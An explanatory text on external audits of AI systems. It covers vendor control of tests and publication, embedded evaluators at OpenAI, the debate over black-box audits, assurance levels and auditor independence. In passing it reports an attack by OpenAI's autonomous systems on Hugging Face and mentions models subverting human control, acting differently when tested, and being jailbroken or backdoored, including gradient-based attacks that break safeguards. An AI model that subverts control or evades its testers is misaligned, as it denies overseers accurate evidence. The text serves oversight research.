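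A vendor can also change a system while researchers are studying it. During the 2020 US election campaign, Facebook (now Meta) worked with outside academics on experiments with its users. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved randomly chosen users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. They reported in *Science* in 2023 that the switch had no significant effect on political polarisation. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, presented the studies as further evidence that the platforms' main features do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation.

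In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out, also in *Science*, that Meta had changed the ranking algorithm partway through, as part of emergency measures around the election. The share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by at least 24%. For part of the experiment, the academics had therefore compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that contained less untrustworthy news than usual. Guess and colleagues accepted that a different algorithm might have produced different results. Meta had publicly announced temporary election measures at the time.

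Because Guess and colleagues assigned users at random, their comparison is still valid for the algorithm Meta ran during the experiment. It is much weaker evidence about the algorithm Meta runs in an ordinary month. The academics could not prevent Meta from changing the algorithm, and could not repeat the experiment later without the company's help. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, praised the research as rigorous but described the arrangement as "independence by permission".

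A vendor's control over publication can matter as much as its control over the test. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that outsiders could freely publish their own tests of a released model but needed approval to publish results from pre-release testing. It also had the final say over which parts of testers' reports went into its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. OpenAI has since described its confidentiality and publication terms more fully in *strengthening safety with external testing*.

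Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice on 10% of eviction questions, and its vendor invites ten groups to ask 50 questions each before release. Any one group has about an 11% chance of finding two failures or fewer, so the vendor has a 69% chance of receiving at least one report with a failure rate of 4% or less. If the groups need the vendor's approval to publish, it can release that report and hold back the others. Readers can't rule this out unless they know how many groups tested the model and what each found, though OpenAI's rule is not evidence that the company has done it.

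### Models that outsiders could not test

Sometimes a vendor gives only a few organisations access to a model, and everyone else has to judge it without using it. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. The company's Project Glasswing programme gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much the model helped to find them in practice. One likely reason is that a working exploit is easy to recognise as a success. To judge whether a model makes flaws easier to find, an outsider would also need to know how many false leads it produced, how much expert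 help it had and what older tools would have found in the same code.

Anthropic had a reasonable safety argument for the restriction. Outsiders can test Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, but it has safeguards that Mythos Preview's users may not have faced. An outsider who sees Fable refuse to write an exploit learns something about the safeguards but very little about the model's ability.

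Governments can also keep testers away from a model. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing anonymous sources in Politico, reports that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". It was the second time that month Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute, which had typically tested models before release. Neither company had confirmed the report when Kelly's article appeared.

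Once the models were public, the institute could query them like anybody else. But it would have lost the chance to find a fault before users did, along with any help or unfiltered version that the companies might have supplied. Vendors are usually pictured as guarding their products, but these vendors may have been willing to allow the tests.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, each offered to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Altman promised them "employee-like access". The offers followed alarm over an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported the idea, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

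Earlier invited tests often examined only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

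On 18 September more than 100 people signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and also Joy Buolamwini, Miles Brundage and Stephen Casper, whose audits and proposals appear earlier. They asked companies to accept five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and control what they write. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and never make payment depend on the findings.
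2. Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact only for a limited time and for a few reasons, such as security and privacy.
4. Companies do not retaliate over unflattering results, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off funding.
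5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Four days later OpenAI published its own list of four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is normal for security holes and protects users. But the evaluator then needs the right to report that the fault existed, or readers will learn only about the repaired system.

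In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, the company named four organisations that would take part: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they will investigate: whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens while OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. It published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's. Set beside the letter, they are a mixture of concessions and limits:

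| What the letter's signatories wanted | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Access equal to that of highly privileged staff | Transluce gets a handful of models and selected tests, which it calls "not comparable" to an employee's access |
| Candid conversations with staff | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list |
| Direct contact with the board | Transluce can take concerns to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its full report |
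| Publication with narrow, temporary redactions | OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |
| No payment that depends on findings | Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides workspace |

Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo may tell readers only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

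Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to people outside the approved list.

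By 4 December one of the evaluators had joined the dispute. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite result. If Apollo finds no subversion in that part of the training, this will be little evidence about the rest, just as the HireVue audit was little evidence about HireVue's other products. Unlike HireVue's auditor, Apollo negotiated the right to describe these limits publicly, and it has already begun to do so.

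### Five objections to black-box audits and one auditor's reply

Experts disagree about whether auditors need such access at all. In 2024, Casper and colleagues gave five reasons why sending inputs and reading outputs is not enough. O'Neil, whose firm audits algorithms for companies and regulators, answered each of them in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe.

Casper and colleagues first argue that nobody can try every possible input, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and tend to miss jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model). O'Neil replies that she does not guess, because she uses all the historical data she can get and so sees how a system treated actual people. This is a very good answer for a hiring tool that has screened thousands of applicants. But she gets the data from the company,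 sometimes because a regulator insists, and Casper and colleagues would probably count such deployment records as outside-the-box access. An uninvited auditor doesn't have these records, and they can't contain an attack that nobody has tried yet.

Another objection is that a black-box auditor cannot study a system's parts separately. O'Neil agrees but says this doesn't matter, because an audit should decide whether something is going wrong and leave the cause to whoever fixes it. Two imaginary chatbots show when she is right. One has a model that gives dangerous answers to 2.5% of risky questions and a filter that blocks 20% of those answers. The other has a model that gives dangerous answers to 40% of risky questions and a filter that blocks 95% of them. Users of either chatbot get dangerous answers to 2% of risky questions, so an audit of outcomes would correctly rate them equal. But if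 somebody gets around the filter, steals the weights or runs the model inside the company without the filter, the second model gives dangerous answers 16 times as often as the first.

Casper and colleagues also warn that black-box results can mislead. A system may pass statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased, and a vendor that knows the tests can change the system's answers for those cases alone. O'Neil says she does not care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes, and that a good audit uses a battery of tests. Her approach works if the tests resemble real use and the system behaves the same way outside them. When Meta cleaned up the searches that Japanese regulators ran, as described earlier, the results were consistent but not representative.

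The two sides disagree less about explanations than they seem to. Casper and colleagues say that black-box methods often misidentify which part of an input caused a decision, and that language models' accounts of their own decisions tend not to match how they made them. O'Neil thinks that explanations of algorithms are nearly always nonsense and that auditors should test for harm instead. Testing for harm suits a study of whether a lender treats two groups equally, but statistics about a group can't show why one borrower was rejected, even when she has a legal right to know. White-box methods might, although Casper and colleagues concede that these are imperfect too.

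Their last objection is that black-box audits give developers little help with repairs. A developer can train a model on the failures the auditor found, but this may not fix the underlying problem. O'Neil replies that repairs are not an auditor's job, and that an auditor paid to fix problems would have a reason to look for fixable ones. She is right about the conflict of interest. An outsider can check whether a repair worked without knowing how the vendor made it, for example by testing the model on questions the outsider has not published.

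O'Neil's reply hardly covers the search for dangerous abilities. With access to a model's gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt are likely to break the safeguards instead of trying prompts one by one. The auditor can also fine-tune the model on a few examples to find out whether an ability that the developer tried to remove comes back. Historical records would not reveal either of these things. Uninvited auditors can use some of these methods by developing attacks on open models and then trying them on closed ones. Researchers produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

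The two sides are therefore right about different questions:

| Audit question | Evidence that would answer it | Whose argument fits |
|---|---|---|
| Did learners of English get worse eviction advice last year? | Real conversations, or a realistic sample | O'Neil's |
| Has the vendor's repair closed the gap? | A new test of outcomes | O'Neil's |
| Does a filter hide dangerous knowledge in the model? | Tests without the filter, and fine-tuning | Casper and colleagues' |
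| Why did the system reject this particular borrower? | Access to the model's workings, though current methods may still fail | Casper and colleagues' |
| Did managers know about the problem and ignore it? | Documents and interviews | Casper and colleagues' |

Casper and colleagues also argue that a poor audit can do harm if it persuades the public or a regulator to trust a system that nobody has examined properly. HireVue's announcement is a fair example. But the fault there was basing a broad claim on a narrow audit, and a vendor could do the same with the results of a narrow white-box test.

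They also argue that deeper access doesn't require handing over the weights. Auditors could send their tests through a special API that runs them on the real model without revealing its weights. In one version, auditors write and debug their tests with full access to a mock model and mock data, then submit them for the company to run on the real system. For anything more sensitive, auditors could work in a secure room on the company's premises. The API would suit a university laboratory, but the company would still run the test, so the auditor would have to trust that it had used the right model.

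### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues approach the problem from the reader's side. Instead of asking whether an audit was black-box or white-box, they ask how confident anyone should be in its conclusions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The evidence an auditor might need includes a model's internals, records of its training and of how the company used its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. The auditor needs more of it at each level:

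| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Conclusions mainly about one particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less trust in the company's statements | A broader assessment of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
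| AAL-3 | Access deep enough to check more of the remaining assumptions | Greater confidence about the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence that does not depend on the company's honesty | Ruling out any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

On this scale, Transluce's pilot would probably fall short of AAL-2. Transluce's staff will see internal material that outside evaluators generally have not had, including the models' raw reasoning. But they will examine one kind of test for six weeks, which is much narrower than assessing the whole company.

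The levels also show how hard it is to rule out deception. Even AAL-2, which no developer is yet obliged to reach, requires the auditor to trust some of what the company says. Brundage and colleagues therefore want research and trial audits to make the two highest levels possible. They also want audit reports to state their assumptions, and conclusions to lapse when an assumption stops being true. Such a rule would have suited the Facebook experiment, whose result depended on which ranking algorithm Meta was running.

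An auditor can reach a high level without asking the right question. Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for audits of safety and security, which they define to include false information that harms users. An auditor could still spend a year inside a company, reach AAL-2 on the theft of model weights and never send the chatbot a question in halting English. The tenants' association would not reach the first level, because it has no access to non-public information, but its test might be the only evidence about the advice tenants receive.

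### The cost to independence

Evaluators with access inside a company can learn things that no outsider could. NPR mentions a recent report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models, which caused concern among researchers and calls for regulation. Nobody could have measured that use by querying Claude. But these evaluators depend on the company for future access, which raises the question of how far readers can trust them.

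Transluce has taken sensible precautions. It accepts no money from OpenAI, and it will publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved or refused. But OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request. The two organisations also plan a larger assessment in early 2027 and have not settled its terms. Transluce therefore has a reason to avoid a quarrel with OpenAI, even if nobody there threatens it.

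Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but these ties are a reason not to treat it as an independent audit.

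Some critics doubt that the wider group of evaluators is independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that people move between the evaluators, the AI companies and the charities that fund safety research. Page Hedley, who runs one of the AI Evaluator Forum's member organisations and signed its letter, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. A board member of METR was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. He adds that many of the Forum's twelve members grew with money from donors in effective altruism, a movement that has made risks from advanced AI one of its priorities.

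None of this shows that any evaluator has changed a finding, and few people could do the work without having spent time in the industry. Bak-Coleman's evidence counts more strongly against the idea that several evaluators automatically provide several independent checks. Evaluators who share funders, former colleagues and a view of which risks matter may all overlook the same problem. The letter's definition of independence covers ownership, business ties and payment for particular results, but it does not exclude shared donors or past jobs. Its signatories do want evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest.

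Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want a public body to oversee auditors, as one already does for financial auditing in the United States, and new ways of paying for audits that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

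Evaluators also lose some independence when they send a test through a vendor's API, because the vendor sees the questions and can then prepare for them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy from the vendor as much as the vendor needs it from them. In a trial reported in August 2026, AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage runs, tested Google's Gemini with prompts that Google never saw, while Google kept its model secret. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the two sides used hardware attestation, in which a computer gives cryptographic proof of what it is running, and agreed on redactions to the code. The auditors still had to trust Google for part of the process, but this is one of the few arrangements in which deeper cooperation gave the vendor less knowledge of the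 test.

If a vendor offered the tenants' association a set of real eviction conversations, with names removed, the association should probably accept, because no outside test could replace them. It should finish and publish its own test first, so that the vendor's conditions cannot affect those results. Before looking at the conversations, it should get in writing how the vendor selected them, a date after which it may publish its findings, and the right to say what it asked for and did not get.
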